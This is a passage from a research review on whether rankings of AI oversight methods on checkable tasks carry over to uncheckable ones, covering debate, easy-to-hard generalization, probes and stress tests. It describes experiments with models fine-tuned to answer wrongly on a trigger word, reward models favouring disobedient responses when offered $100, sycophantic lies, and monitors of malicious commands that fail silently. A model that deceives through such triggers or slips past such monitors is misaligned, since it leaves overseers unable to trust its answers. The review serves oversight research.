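*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) compared human judges with weaker AI judges on ten little-known scientific and technological topics. Judges chose between a true and a false statement, then chose again after reading arguments from Claude Opus 4.5. Each of the 507 human participants judged one case in one of five versions of the experiment. About half began with a mistaken general belief about the topic.

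| Judge | Method | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| People | Consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Debate | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Consultancy | 84.4% | 76.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | Debate | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Gemma 3 4B | Debate | 72.3% | 47.5% |

People became significantly more accurate with debate but not with consultancy. This is weaker evidence for ranking debate above consultancy than it looks, because the debate group started 10 points below the consultancy group and finished only 9 points above it. With roughly 100 people in each group, a 9-point difference in final accuracy could easily arise by chance. Neither method helped Claude Sonnet 4, and its final accuracy did not differ significantly between them.

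The paper's title is too sweeping, since debate helped GPT-5.2. Debate also raised Gemini 2.5 Pro from 50.3% to 60.1% when the researchers told it to start with a particular belief, which was correct in half the runs. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it gives the judge information it lacks. The AI judges had probably read many of the relevant facts in training, and some were close to the debater in ability. Replacing human judges with models therefore changed the gap between judge and debater, and Kenton had already found across nine tasks that this gap could change the ranking.

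Three ways of combining several judges' answers did rank in the same order for people and for panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4. Weighting votes by confidence was the most accurate (65.3% for people and 55.3% for Claude), followed by a simple majority vote (62.5% and 53.8%) and then discussion (62.2% and 50.0%). This is only modest support for ranking transfer, because the human scores for majority vote and discussion are almost equal, and the discussion scores measure the accuracy of individuals rather than groups.

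*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) used human judges for claims about COVID-19, but only AI judges for its additional test on climate claims. Similar results would support debate for both subjects and both kinds of judge, but different results could be due to either the subject or the judge. Researchers can avoid some of this uncertainty by changing the task and the judge separately.

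People may also defer to an AI system because they expect it to be right, and assigned consultancy does not reproduce this well. In *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), 192 people each answered four two-choice questions on law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. They knew the AI model was right most of the time, and its own answer was correct on three of the four. Everyone could question the model, and half first read its arguments for both answers, which amounts to a one-round debate.

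Participants' accuracy rose from about 55% to 71%, but they would have reached 75% by always accepting the model's answer. Those who read both arguments reached 73% and the others 69%, but the overall difference was not significant. Those who read both arguments were significantly more accurate on questions the model got wrong, though Recchia and colleagues had not planned this comparison. Showing both arguments might therefore have done better in a test where the model was wrong more often. In a second experiment, people became more confident in the model's answers after researching them online, even when the answers were wrong.

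Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed Bowman and colleagues' sandwiching experiment. On the exam questions, participants were less likely to be right when they exchanged more than one message with the model, although harder questions may have prompted longer conversations. Recchia and colleagues suspect that participants outscored the model partly by answering the questions they knew and accepting its answers to the rest. This works as long as people know things the model doesn't, an advantage that shrinks as models improve.

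## Whether results on easy tasks predict results on hard ones

People can usually check the easy questions in a subject even when they can't check the hard ones. A teacher who can't follow a research proof can still mark a school mathematics exam. Extrapolating from easy questions to hard ones is therefore the most studied way to predict performance on uncheckable tasks from performance on checkable ones. Researchers label the easy questions, measure how performance changes as the questions get harder, and hope the trend continues once nobody can label them.

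Studies of difficulty often mix two questions. One is whether a model trained on easy examples does well on hard ones, called easy-to-hard generalization. The other is whether the method that does best on easy examples is still the best on hard ones. Rankings transfer only if the order of methods stays the same. Suppose method A scores 90% on easy questions and 70% on hard ones, while method B scores 85% and 75%. Both generalize well, but their order reverses. Scores can also fall without changing the order, as they did on the new ImageNet test.

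### Training on easy examples

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, trained language models on either easy or hard questions and tested them on hard ones. They used four datasets of science questions, general-knowledge trivia and mathematics word problems. They defined difficulty in seven ways, including school grade, expert ratings, the number of reasoning steps and how well smaller models could learn to predict the answer. Their measure is the supervision gap recovered, or SGR:

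SGR = (easy − unsupervised) / (hard − unsupervised)

The three terms in the SGR are accuracies on hard questions. If a model gets 50% right without training, 58% after training on easy examples and 60% after training on hard ones, the SGR is 0.8. Unlike PGR, the SGR uses the strong model's accuracy without any supervision as its baseline.

With at most ten easy examples in its prompt, Llama 2 (70 billion parameters) recovered between 70% and 100% of the gap for all six human measures of difficulty. It recovered less when the examples were much easier than the test questions. On college science and mathematics questions, it recovered 74% with eighth-grade examples and 57% with third-grade ones. Easy examples could work better than hard ones if the hard ones were mislabelled more often, for instance 20% of the time compared with 10%. Hase and colleagues think the examples draw out knowledge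 the model already has, which fits the elicitation argument, but they could not rule out that the models had already seen the test questions.

They tried prompting, linear probes and fine-tuning, mainly to show that the result did not depend on the training method. A developer can learn from this that easy labels are useful, but not which of the three methods to use on hard questions.

Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, started from the idea that judging a solution is easier than writing one. They used MATH, a set of competition problems rated from level 1 to level 5, and treated levels 1 to 3 as easy. They trained reward models on the easy problems and used them to choose among a language model's solutions to both easy and hard problems. On easy problems, weighting each solution's vote by the reward model's score worked better than simply taking the most common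 answer, and the advantage was larger on hard problems.

### A finer scale of difficulty

Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, are much less optimistic. They did not rely on human judgements of difficulty. Instead, they collected the results of more than 4,000 language models on each of six benchmarks and fitted the Rasch model, a standard tool in educational testing. It gives each question a difficulty β and each language model an ability θ:

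P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − β))

A model whose ability equals a question's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering correctly, and a model whose ability is two units above the difficulty has an 88% chance. Kordi and colleagues sorted each benchmark into ten equal bins by difficulty, fine-tuned a model on one bin and tested it on the other nine. They repeated this with seven models of 1 to 14 billion parameters.

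Training helped most in neighbouring bins and less in more distant ones. Sometimes the trained model did worse than it had before training. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam questions, a model trained on the easiest bin did well on nearby bins, but its performance fell quickly in the harder half.

Their difficulty scores barely agreed with human measures. The number of reasoning steps had a rank correlation of 0.49 with model difficulty on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, but −0.08 on MATH. Questions that people call hard may therefore include many that are easy for models, which could make easy-to-hard generalization look better than it is. Human difficulty still matters for oversight because it determines where people can no longer provide labels, but model difficulty is more relevant to whether the model can use what it has learned from those labels.

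The two studies contradict each other less than their titles suggest. Hase and colleagues divided the gain from training on easy data by the gain from training on hard data, while Kordi and colleagues reported only the change from the untrained model. On ARC, a set of school science questions, training on data of any difficulty hardly helped. If hard data adds almost nothing, easy data can be nearly as good and still be of little use.

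Two papers suggest that the answer depends on the task and the kind of training. *Every Coin Has Two Sides* (2026) studied on-policy distillation, in which a student learns from a teacher's predictions on the student's own attempts. Training on grade-school problems produced average scores within two points of those from training on extremely hard problems. *Understanding Curriculum Learning in Large Language Models via Cross-Difficulty Optimization Dynamics* (2026) found that training on the hardest Sudoku puzzles strongly improved performance on easier ones, but that this effect was much weaker for math word problems and code.

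The Rasch model assumes that rankings carry over from easy questions to hard ones, so it can't be used to test whether they do. Its formula gives the more able of two models a better chance on every question, however hard, which rules out any interaction that could reverse their order. Testing this assumption for oversight methods requires scores for several methods at each level of difficulty.

### Whether the best method stays best

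Few studies report separate scores on easy and hard problems for several training methods. Kordi and colleagues used only one method, so their experiment gives no ranking. Sun and colleagues do report such scores, for a model with 7 billion parameters. Their methods include supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to imitate worked solutions, and ReST-EM, which retrains it on its own successful solutions. They also include iterative DPO, which trains it on pairs of better and worse solutions, and PPO, a form of reinforcement learning. In two variants, the model also practised on hard problems, and a reward model trained on easy problems scored its attempts. The table shows accuracy in per cent for two sources of training data.

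| Method | PRM800K, easy | PRM800K, hard | MetaMath, easy | MetaMath, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 28.2 | 12.2 | 44.1 | 14.9 |
| ReST-EM | 33.2 | 12.6 | 50.4 | 14.5 |
| Iterative DPO | 42.0 | 12.2 | 53.8 | 16.0 |
| Iterative DPO, with hard problems | Not reported | Not reported | 49.6 | 10.7 |
| PPO | 42.0 | 14.1 | 50.8 | 15.3 |
| PPO, with hard problems | 45.4 | 14.9 | 53.8 | 16.0 |

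With both PRM800K and MetaMath data, the best method on easy problems was also the best on hard ones, counting a tie for first place in the MetaMath results. The rest of the ranking was less stable. With PRM800K, iterative DPO led supervised fine-tuning by almost 14 points on easy problems but had no lead on hard ones. With MetaMath, the version of iterative DPO trained on hard problems scored 5.5 points higher than supervised fine-tuning on easy problems but 4.2 points lower on hard ones.

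These results are weaker evidence than they appear in the table. The test had 262 hard problems, so the difference between the lowest and highest scores with PRM800K, 12.2% and 14.9%, is only seven problems. Sun and colleagues also chose when to stop reinforcement learning by checking accuracy on validation problems from all five levels. This requires labels for hard problems and may have helped some methods more than others.

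*ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) compared 25 verifiers, which are models that check another model's work. Each had to find the first mistake in a mathematical solution or report that there was none. The solutions came from four sets of problems, ranging from grade-school to Olympiad level. Six verifiers were process reward models, and the others were general language models prompted to act as critics. The score, F1, is high only if a verifier recognises both flawed and correct solutions.

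Across all 25 verifiers, the rank correlation between scores on GSM8K, the easiest set, and Omni-MATH, which has the lowest average scores, is 0.90. Among the six process reward models, it is only 0.43. Much of the agreement across all 25 probably reflects large differences in general ability, as with the model rankings discussed earlier.

| Process reward model | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH |
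|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork 7B | 70.8 | 53.6 | 22.9 | 21.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B, trained on PRM800K | 68.2 | 62.6 | 50.7 | 44.3 |
| Skywork 1.5B | 59.0 | 48.0 | 19.3 | 19.2 |
| RLHFlow Mistral 8B | 50.4 | 33.4 | 13.8 | 15.8 |
| Math-Shepherd 7B | 47.9 | 29.5 | 24.8 | 23.8 |
| RLHFlow DeepSeek 8B | 38.8 | 33.8 | 16.9 | 16.9 |

The top model on GSM8K scored 23.3 points below the best model on Omni-MATH. Going one step up in difficulty, to MATH, was enough to identify the best model in this case, even though the rank correlation between MATH and Omni-MATH is also 0.43.

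The reversal has at least two plausible causes. Zheng and colleagues set the Skywork models' cut-off between good and bad steps to maximise their GSM8K scores, which may have put them ahead there. The Qwen model was also trained on steps labelled by people, whereas Math-Shepherd and similar models were trained on automatic labels, which count a step as good if it tends to lead to the right final answer. These automatic labels become less reliable as problems get harder. On GSM8K, 3.5% of solutions with the right final answer contained a faulty step, compared with 51.8% on Omni-MATH. A training method that relies on final answers can therefore look good on easy problems, where right answers nearly always come from sound reasoning.

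Later results are more reassuring. In *Error Typing for Smarter Rewards* (2025), a newer Qwen process reward model scored 82.4 on GSM8K and 66.3 on Omni-MATH, a much smaller drop than most of the older models had. The newer Qwen model, the older Qwen model, Math-PSA and Math-Shepherd also ranked in that order on all four sets.

*AgentV-RL* (2026) tests five language models as verifiers, each choosing among 128 solutions to a problem. The same two models came first and second on grade-school problems, MATH problems and questions from the Chinese university entrance exam. On the 2024 AIME exam, they tied with a third model. That exam has only 30 questions, and the best verifiers got just two more right than the worst, so the tie is weak evidence about whether the order would hold with more questions of that difficulty.

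*Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026) compared training methods on tasks such as planning, where a model might train on three-step problems and be tested on five-step ones. GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, generalized best, and every method except ordinary supervised fine-tuning improved performance on hard problems. Probes may behave differently. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (Mallen, Brumley and colleagues, 2023) found that a probe that did relatively poorly on easy questions transferred well to harder ones.

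So the best method on easy problems has often been the best, or tied for best, on hard ones, with one serious exception. But this rests on a few comparisons, nearly all in mathematics. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey, similarly finds that most of the evidence on rewards that need little human labelling comes from mathematics and code, where outcomes are easy to check.

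### Past the last labelled level

The hard questions in these studies still have answers that experts agree on. For *ProcessBench*, Zheng and colleagues recruited annotators with doctoral-level mathematical expertise and gave them reference solutions because even these experts hesitated without them. The researchers discarded about 30% of the solutions because no three of up to five annotators agreed on where the first mistake was. The discarded solutions are probably the closest thing in the project to an uncheckable task, and nobody knows how the verifiers would rank on them. Hase and colleagues similarly warn that their results may not extend to unsolved scientific questions.

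Harder questions also tend to resemble easier ones in form, and changing the form can matter more than changing the difficulty. *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* found that models had more trouble applying a procedure presented in a new form than solving longer problems in a familiar one. Going from exam questions to judging safety research changes both the form and the difficulty.

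Even if only difficulty changed, a trend among labelled questions would not determine the results on harder questions that no one can label. In this invented example, people can label questions at difficulty levels 1 to 5, and the scores are percentages.

| Level | 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method A | 88 | 76 | 64 | 52 | 40 |
| Method B | 70 | 64 | 58 | 52 | 46 |

Method A loses 6 points with each level of difficulty, and method B loses 3. A scores higher at every level where people can label the tasks, so the ranking looks stable. But the two methods tie at level 7, and by level 9 B is 6 points ahead.

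A's lead shrinks from 18 points at level 1 to 6 at level 5, so a careful developer might predict the crossing by assuming that the lines stay straight. If A's lead instead settled at 6 points after level 5, A would remain the better choice. The developer might not be able to tell from the measurements which is more likely, because with 250 questions per level and independent errors, the standard error of each lead is about 4 points.

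Sun and colleagues found a shrinking lead on programming problems. They compared a single answer from a 34-billion-parameter model with the best of 16 answers, as chosen by a reward model trained on introductory problems. The reward model raised average accuracy by 12.0 points on introductory problems, 6.4 on interview problems and 1.5 on competition problems. This could be the start of a reversal in the ranking, or it could just reflect both scores getting close to zero, where there is less room for a difference. The log-odds scale used in the Rasch model partly corrects for this. On that scale the lead still falls from 0.50 to 0.18, though the 0.18 comes from only 100 competition problems.

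A developer would also need to know how difficult the target task is. *A Shared Geometry of Difficulty in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) found that models' internal activations contain information about how hard people find mathematics problems. It is unclear whether this extends to areas where difficulty is more subjective. School grades only cover what schools teach, and estimating a question's difficulty with the Rasch model requires knowing which answers were right. Even a developer who knew that the lines crossed at level 7 would not know whether the target task was above or below that level.

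## Tests that put back the features of uncheckable tasks

Harder questions reproduce only one feature of uncheckable tasks, their difficulty. In these tasks, wrong answers may also be appealing, nearly all the examples may be of one kind, and some questions may have no answer. Researchers can add these features to a task that has an answer key, then see whether the best method still ranks first.

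### Shortcuts that ordinary tests miss

Clymer and colleagues built two kinds of shift between training and test examples. Extreme shifts change the subject, difficulty, language or setting of the questions, but are not designed to trick the model. Each probing shift tests whether a reward model has learned a particular wrong lesson.

The same training can score very well on extreme shifts and poorly on probing ones. Clymer and colleagues trained a reward model based on the open language model LLaMA-30B only on answers to Python programming questions. It picked the better of two answers about US history 84% of the time. But when the instructions were to give a wrong answer to a science question, it picked the response that followed them only 42% of the time, worse than chance. Reward models trained on ordinary instructions also preferred disobedient responses when the prompt offered $100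 for disobeying.

Clymer and colleagues suspect that these models had learned to favour responses resembling text on the internet. They compared the trained model with a rule that needs no training, which is to choose whichever response the language model predicts better. The trained model agreed with this rule more often (70% of test examples) than it chose the right response (66%). A preference for predictable responses doesn't show on most ordinary questions, because the good answer is also the predictable one. Larger models did better on extreme shifts but, on average, no better on probing ones.

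To compare training methods, they defined differential elicitation (DE):

DE = (S − Z) / T

S is the accuracy on the test examples after training, and Z is the accuracy of the predictability rule. T is the best accuracy achieved by training the model on examples from the test side of the jump. If S is 75%, Z is 60% and T is 90%, the DE is about 0.17. Like PGR, DE requires gold labels.

They tested eight methods. LoRA fine-tuning, the standard approach, trains a small set of added weights. Several others leave the weights unchanged and look in the model's activations for a direction that separates good responses from bad ones. One of these, contrast-consistent search (CCS), needs no labels. Collin Burns and colleagues introduced it in 2022. It turns each question into a contradictory pair, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No", and looks for a direction that separates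 the two halves of each pair.

| Method | Average DE, extreme shifts | Average DE, probing shifts |
|---|---|---|
| LoRA fine-tuning | 0.07 | 0.09 |
| Mass mean shift | 0.07 | 0.14 |
| Contrastive representation arithmetic | 0.03 | 0.10 |
| Few-shot prompting | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| Linear artificial tomography, first prompt | 0.01 | 0.13 |
| Linear artificial tomography, second prompt | −0.03 | 0.11 |
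| Prompt tuning | −0.06 | 0.09 |
| CCS | −0.20 | 0.16 |
| *Random guessing* | −0.24 | 0.08 |

CCS ranks last of the eight methods on extreme shifts and first on probing ones. The rank correlation between the two columns is about −0.23, or about +0.15 without CCS. With only eight methods, a correlation must exceed roughly 0.74 in either direction to be unlikely to arise by chance, so these results are compatible with both a strong reversal and fairly good agreement.

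The loss from choosing the wrong method is more informative here. Choosing mass mean shift for its results on extreme shifts would lose 0.02 on probing shifts, while choosing CCS for its results on probing shifts would lose 0.27 on extreme ones.

The success of CCS looks less impressive when compared with random guessing. T was usually close to 1, so the scores for random guessing imply that the predictability rule was right about 74% of the time on extreme shifts and about 42% on probing ones. Probing shifts can mislead a model that has learned this rule or something like it, but they can't mislead a random guesser. CCS was right on only 53% of examples of the kind it had trained on. On the 15 hardest shifts, it always beat random guessing, but never by more than 0.14, and by no more than 0.05 on ten of them. It seems to have ranked first partly because it had learned too little to be misled.

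Mass mean shift had the best average on those 15 shifts, 0.12 against a rough ceiling of 0.48. But it was near or below chance on 6 of them, and no method consistently beat the others across shifts.

More encouragingly, in the same experiments, the accuracy of LLaMA-30B after LoRA fine-tuning correlated across all 69 shifts at 0.74 with that of a 3-billion-parameter model, 0.90 with a 7-billion one and 0.95 with a 13-billion one. A developer could therefore use a small model to predict where a larger one will fail, at least within this tenfold range of sizes. These correlations compare shifts, though, so they are weak evidence about whether the methods would keep their order. Among the five methods that look for a direction in the activations, those that did better on familiar examples also did better on the 15 hard shifts, which is better evidence on order. LoRA fine-tuning was an exception,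 with the highest accuracy of all on familiar examples (94%) but an average DE of only 0.04.

Replacing 6 of the 650 training examples with labelled examples of the kind used in the test often changed the results completely. One exception was a model that had learned to prefer shorter responses, which still did so when a tenth of its training examples favoured longer ones. No one can label examples from an uncheckable task to add to the training data.

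### What contrast-consistent search finds

The appeal of CCS for uncheckable tasks is that it relies on logic instead of labels. If a statement is true, its negation is false, whatever the subject. For each contradictory pair, a probe assigns a probability of being true to the version ending in "yes" and to the version ending in "no". CCS then adjusts the probe to minimise

L = [p(yes) − (1 − p(no))]² + min(p(yes), p(no))²

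The first term is zero when the two probabilities sum to 1. The second term is small when at least one of them is close to 0, which keeps the probe from outputting 0.5 for everything. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 give a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.25.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that this loss cannot distinguish truth from any other yes-or-no property of the questions. For example, a probe could give 1 to the "yes" version and 0 to the "no" version of every question with an even number of letters, and do the reverse for all other questions. Its two probabilities for each question would add up to 1 and be completely confident, so its loss would be zero. The proof shows that such probes can exist, but not that CCS will find them. Which property CCS finds depends on which is most prominent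 in the model's activations.

Farquhar and colleagues added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of prompts containing film reviews. Probes trained without labels on Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, had been good at telling positive reviews from negative ones. With the extra words, their accuracy fell to 50%, and many sorted the reviews by the added word instead. When the prompt gave the opinion of a character called Alice, the probes learned Alice's opinion.

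In a subtler version, the prompt showed that Alice always gives wrong answers about companies but left the last question for her to answer. Nearly half of the CCS probes then predicted her wrong answer, although the probes differed only in their random starting values. Two simpler methods, principal component analysis (PCA) and k-means clustering, stayed accurate. PCA here picks the direction along which the contradictory pairs differ most, without a consistency rule. CCS and PCA had made similar predictions on ordinary data, so a standard test would have given little reason to prefer one to the other.

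Mallen and colleagues added another feature that worries safety researchers, a model whose own answers are untrustworthy. They fine-tuned 96 models to answer correctly when the prompt mentioned Alice and to make systematic mistakes when it mentioned Bob. They then trained seven kinds of probe on easy questions that mentioned Alice and tested them on hard questions that mentioned Bob. The best probe, logistic regression on contradictory pairs, recovered 75% of the gap between the models' answers to Bob prompts and the truth, as far as the truth could be read from their activations on Alice prompts. CCS recovered 54%.

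Changing only the wording of the prompts could reverse the order of two probes. With a single template for every question, CCS on Mistral 7B recovered 67% of the gap and ordinary logistic regression 63%. With a mixture of templates, logistic regression rose to 70% and CCS fell to −1%. The ranking of all seven probes was more stable, with a rank correlation of about 0.74 between the single template and the mixture. A third set of templates, which ended every prompt with the same question, gave a ranking that had a correlation of about 0.55 with the single template's and 0.43 with the mixture's. The two probes that tied for first on the single template were at most 13 percentage points behind the best probe on the other two sets. The ranking therefore transferred fairly well, although this result comes from one model and most of the probes used labels.

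### Salient cues, lopsided data and questions with no answer

In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) modeled their tests on what they expect real uncheckable tasks to be like. They argue that standard datasets make unsupervised elicitation and easy-to-hard methods look better than they are, because no feature is more salient to the model than truth, true and false examples are equally common in training, and every question has a definite answer.

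Canavan and colleagues compared prompting methods with probes. In bootstrapped prompting, a model labels some examples, and those labels go into the prompt for the next round. The probes included CCS, PCA and an easy-to-hard probe trained on labelled comparisons of which number is larger. The researchers also tested CCS combined with easy labels, and ensembles of many random probes or many PCA directions. They used prompts and probes with gold labels as an upper limit. The models were versions of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters.

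The researchers tested noticeable cues on the smaller model. In one test, the task was to identify which of two solutions to a GSM8K mathematics problem was correct, and the prompt attributed one of the two, chosen at random, to a professor. Most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. Most stayed within 5 points of their original accuracy when the researchers instead added punctuation to one solution, and within 2 points when they changed its tense.

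Suppose a method is right 85% of the time without the cue, and the cue makes it follow the professor, who is right half the time, on a share s of questions. Its accuracy is then 0.5s + 0.85(1 − s), so a 10-point loss means that s is about 29%. If the professor were always wrong, accuracy would fall by about 24 points for the same s. On real tasks, whatever makes an answer attractive may well be correlated with error, so a test with a random cue could understate the loss of accuracy.

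A cue like this can also reverse a ranking. Suppose method A is right 90% of the time on clean data and method B is right 80% of the time, but A follows the professor on half the questions and B does so on a tenth. With the cue, A scores 70% and B scores 77%.

Two further tests used cues already in the data. LIAR contains political statements labeled for factual accuracy and political leaning. When the prompt asked which statements were factually correct, every method except the PCA ensembles gave answers that matched political leaning better than accuracy. Civil Comments contains comments from news sites. When the prompt asked which were sexually explicit, every method except bootstrapped prompting gave answers that matched toxicity about as well as explicitness, or better. Someone who used either dataset to choose a method that resists misleading cues would therefore have picked one that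 failed on the other.

In the tests of unequal training data, the researchers ran CCS and PCA with a step that subtracts the average activation of all the "yes" versions from each "yes" version, and likewise for "no". This is meant to remove the effect of the word itself. But if every solution in the training set is correct, every "yes" version is true and every "no" version is false, so the subtraction should also remove the difference between true and false. The same should happen if every solution is incorrect. On GSM8K, both probes did get significantly worse when all the training solutions were correct. Surprisingly, when all of them were incorrect, the probes did at least as well as with balanced data.

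Canavan and colleagues also used Ctrl-Z, a set of computer command sequences, some of which download and run a dummy malicious program. They scored methods by the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), where guessing scores 0.5. When 99% or 100% of the training sequences were safe, no method exceeded 0.75 except the easy-to-hard probe on the larger model, which reached 0.87. This probe isn't trained on the command sequences, so their balance can't affect it. On the smaller model it scored 0.67, below the 0.75 that CCS reached with balanced data. A developer who tested the smaller model on balanced data would therefore have preferred CCS, even though the probe did better on the larger model with realistic data.

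Imbalance explains only part of the bad results on Ctrl-Z. In *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, a shorter account of the work, Canavan and colleagues add that the methods already did poorly on balanced data because of cues such as answer length.

For questions with no answer, they mixed GSM8K solutions with political opinions, such as claims about how the law should treat the right to bear arms, and used the 70-billion model. A good method should give correct solutions very high scores, incorrect ones very low scores, and opinions something in between. They measured this as the share of the total variation in scores that comes from differences among the mathematics solutions:

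relative confidence = ½Var(G) / [½Var(G) + ½Var(P) + ¼(μG − μP)²]

G is the set of scores on GSM8K, P is the set of scores on political opinions, and μ is the average of each. If a method's scores have the same average and variance on both, the result is 0.5. If the averages are equal but the variance is 4 on GSM8K and 1 on political opinions, the result is 0.8. Some methods had an AUROC above 0.8 on GSM8K, but none had a relative confidence of 60% or more.

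Bootstrapped prompting was good at mathematics but marked all the politically liberal answers correct. CCS mostly learned to separate mathematics from politics, which also lowers the measure because the averages move apart. A probe trained with gold labels, including a label for opinions, did much better, so the model's activations contained the necessary information. A ranking by accuracy on GSM8K alone would have put bootstrapped prompting near the top without showing that it treated opinions as facts.

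Canavan and colleagues acknowledge several limits of their study. They didn't test weak-to-strong training or any other method that fine-tunes the model, so their results are not direct evidence against the rankings of those methods. They also didn't study models that deliberately interfere with elicitation. Some of their datasets are unrealistic, particularly the mixture of mathematics and politics, where the two halves are so different that a method can separate them without using any information about truth.

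### Silent failure

The researchers could see all of these failures because they had an answer key. Canavan and colleagues warn that the same failures would go unnoticed on real uncheckable tasks. Their example is a developer who uses unsupervised elicitation to detect AI systems breaking the law in ways people would not notice. The method might look reliable on GSM8K and then miss the violations, and nobody would know until something went catastrophically wrong.

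CCS shows why this is hard to catch from the method's own output. A probe that has learned the professor's opinion instead of the truth still gives confident answers, and opposite answers to a statement and its negation. By the proof above, its loss can be as low as that of a probe that has learned the truth, so a developer who monitored the loss would not notice the problem.

Some failures would be easier to notice. If a method marked every liberal opinion correct, someone reading a sample of its answers would probably spot the pattern, because people already know which opinions are liberal. Reading a sample wouldn't reveal a cue that only the model can detect, which is the case Canavan and colleagues worry about most.

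Mallen and colleagues found that, for CCS and a related unsupervised probe, performance on Alice's easy questions predicted performance on Bob's hard ones well, though both probes did rather poorly on the easy questions too. Supervised probes scored higher but were much less predictable. If the pattern for unsupervised probes held on uncheckable tasks, a developer could estimate their performance there from easy questions with known answers. But the mixed templates made CCS useless on Mistral 7B, and an estimate made before the wording changed would not have included that effect.

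### Guessing the right features

A weakness of stress tests is that people have to choose which features to add, and they can't deliberately add a cue they are unable to detect. Even when they know the feature, they may be wrong about its effect. For example, the argument about subtracting averages implied trouble both when the training solutions were all correct and when they were all incorrect, but trouble occurred in only one of these cases.

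Image recognition researchers spent years making models robust to artificial changes, such as added noise or simulated weather. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) tested 204 models under 213 conditions and found that this robustness often carried over little or not at all to changes that arise naturally between datasets. Training on larger and more varied data was the main thing that helped. A method that learns to ignore an inserted professor might likewise gain nothing against cues that nobody inserted.

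Building a test can also introduce shortcuts. In Ctrl-Z, because of how the researchers filtered the data, 58% of the safe sequences contain at least one command written by a weaker AI model, while none of the malicious ones do. A method could therefore partly separate safe from malicious sequences by recognising the weaker model's style. Real attacks may not differ from safe work in this way.

Political leaning in LIAR and toxicity in Civil Comments were already in the data, and they misled most methods. Someone still has to notice and label the competing feature to build tests like these, but they are closer to the real problem than tests with invented cues such as bananas and sheds.

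*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) suggests how much a missing feature could matter. Probes on Llama 3.3 70B trained on any of five ordinary kinds of truth worked well on the other four. Probes trained on sycophantic lies, which tell users what they want to hear, did not work on the ordinary kinds. A probe trained on another sort of lying did worse than chance on them, with an AUROC of about 0.28, so it usually rated false statements above true ones. Training on all the kinds together worked well on every kind. If a developer can label examples with each awkward feature, training on them may well find a single direction in the model that handles them all, but leaving out one kind could be enough to miss it.

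In the same experiments, probes carried over between ordinary truths and sycophancy substantially better in base models than in models trained for chat. Canavan and colleagues aimed to test models without chat training, so the professor's influence might weaken their methods more in a chat model.

Stress tests therefore solve only part of the problem, because a developer still has to ask whether the test includes every feature of safety research that affects some methods more than others. That question is easier to make progress on than whether exam results predict performance on safety research, since people can propose a feature, build it into a test and measure what it does. But different methods survived LIAR and Civil Comments, so rankings may not carry over even from one stress test to another. Canavan and colleagues warn that a method that does well on their benchmarks could still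 fail on a real task with challenges nobody foresaw.

A stress test's usefulness depends on how much the developer knows about the target task. A developer who wants to find malicious commands and knows they are rare can learn more from Ctrl-Z with 99% safe examples than from a balanced exam set. A developer who wants to judge alignment research knows much less about which cues make bad research look convincing to a model, or how often those cues mislead it.

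## What happens when methods are selected by a checkable score

A test can predict performance on the target task fairly well, but it becomes less reliable when someone uses it to pick the best method. The method with the highest score is probably good, but its score probably also reflects some luck or a good fit to that particular test, so it will tend to do worse on the target task than its score suggests. This effect, called the winner's curse, grows as researchers try more methods, and it can become severe when an automated search keeps generating methods until one scores well.

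### The best of nine

Suppose a developer scores nine methods on a proxy task and picks the best. Express each score as a number of standard deviations above or below the average method. If the nine scores are independent draws from a normal distribution, the best will on average be 1.49 standard deviations above the mean. If proxy and target scores are jointly normal with correlation r, then

average target score of the proxy's winner = r × 1.49

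This gives an advantage on the target of 1.19 standard deviations for r = 0.8 and 0.45 for r = 0.3. The winner loses 20% of its apparent advantage in the first case and 70% in the second, but picking it still beats picking at random. With 150 methods, the winner would be about 2.6 standard deviations above average on the proxy, and about 2.1 (r = 0.8) or 0.8 (r = 0.3) on the target. Under these assumptions, testing more methods always helps, although the score overstates the benefit by a growing amount.

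The assumptions are generous. Nine variants of one idea are not independent, so they offer less choice than nine different methods. Nobody can measure r when the target can't be checked. Joint normality also implies that the proxy is as good a guide among the top methods as among average ones, and a single shortcut can make this false.

For example, suppose r = 0.8 across 100 methods, except that one of them exploits a flaw in the test that adds 5 standard deviations to its proxy score and nothing to its target score. That method wins almost every time, although on the target it is on average no better than the rest. The correlation across all 100 falls only to about 0.72, so the formula still predicts a winner about 1.8 standard deviations above average on the target.

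Repeated submissions to one test set cause a similar problem. Suppose 100 equally good models each answer 75% of questions correctly in the long run, and each takes a test of 1,000 questions, with independent errors. The top score will be about 78.4%. If the weak supervisor's score and the ceiling are 10 percentage points apart, luck adds about 0.34 to the top model's performance gap recovered (PGR).

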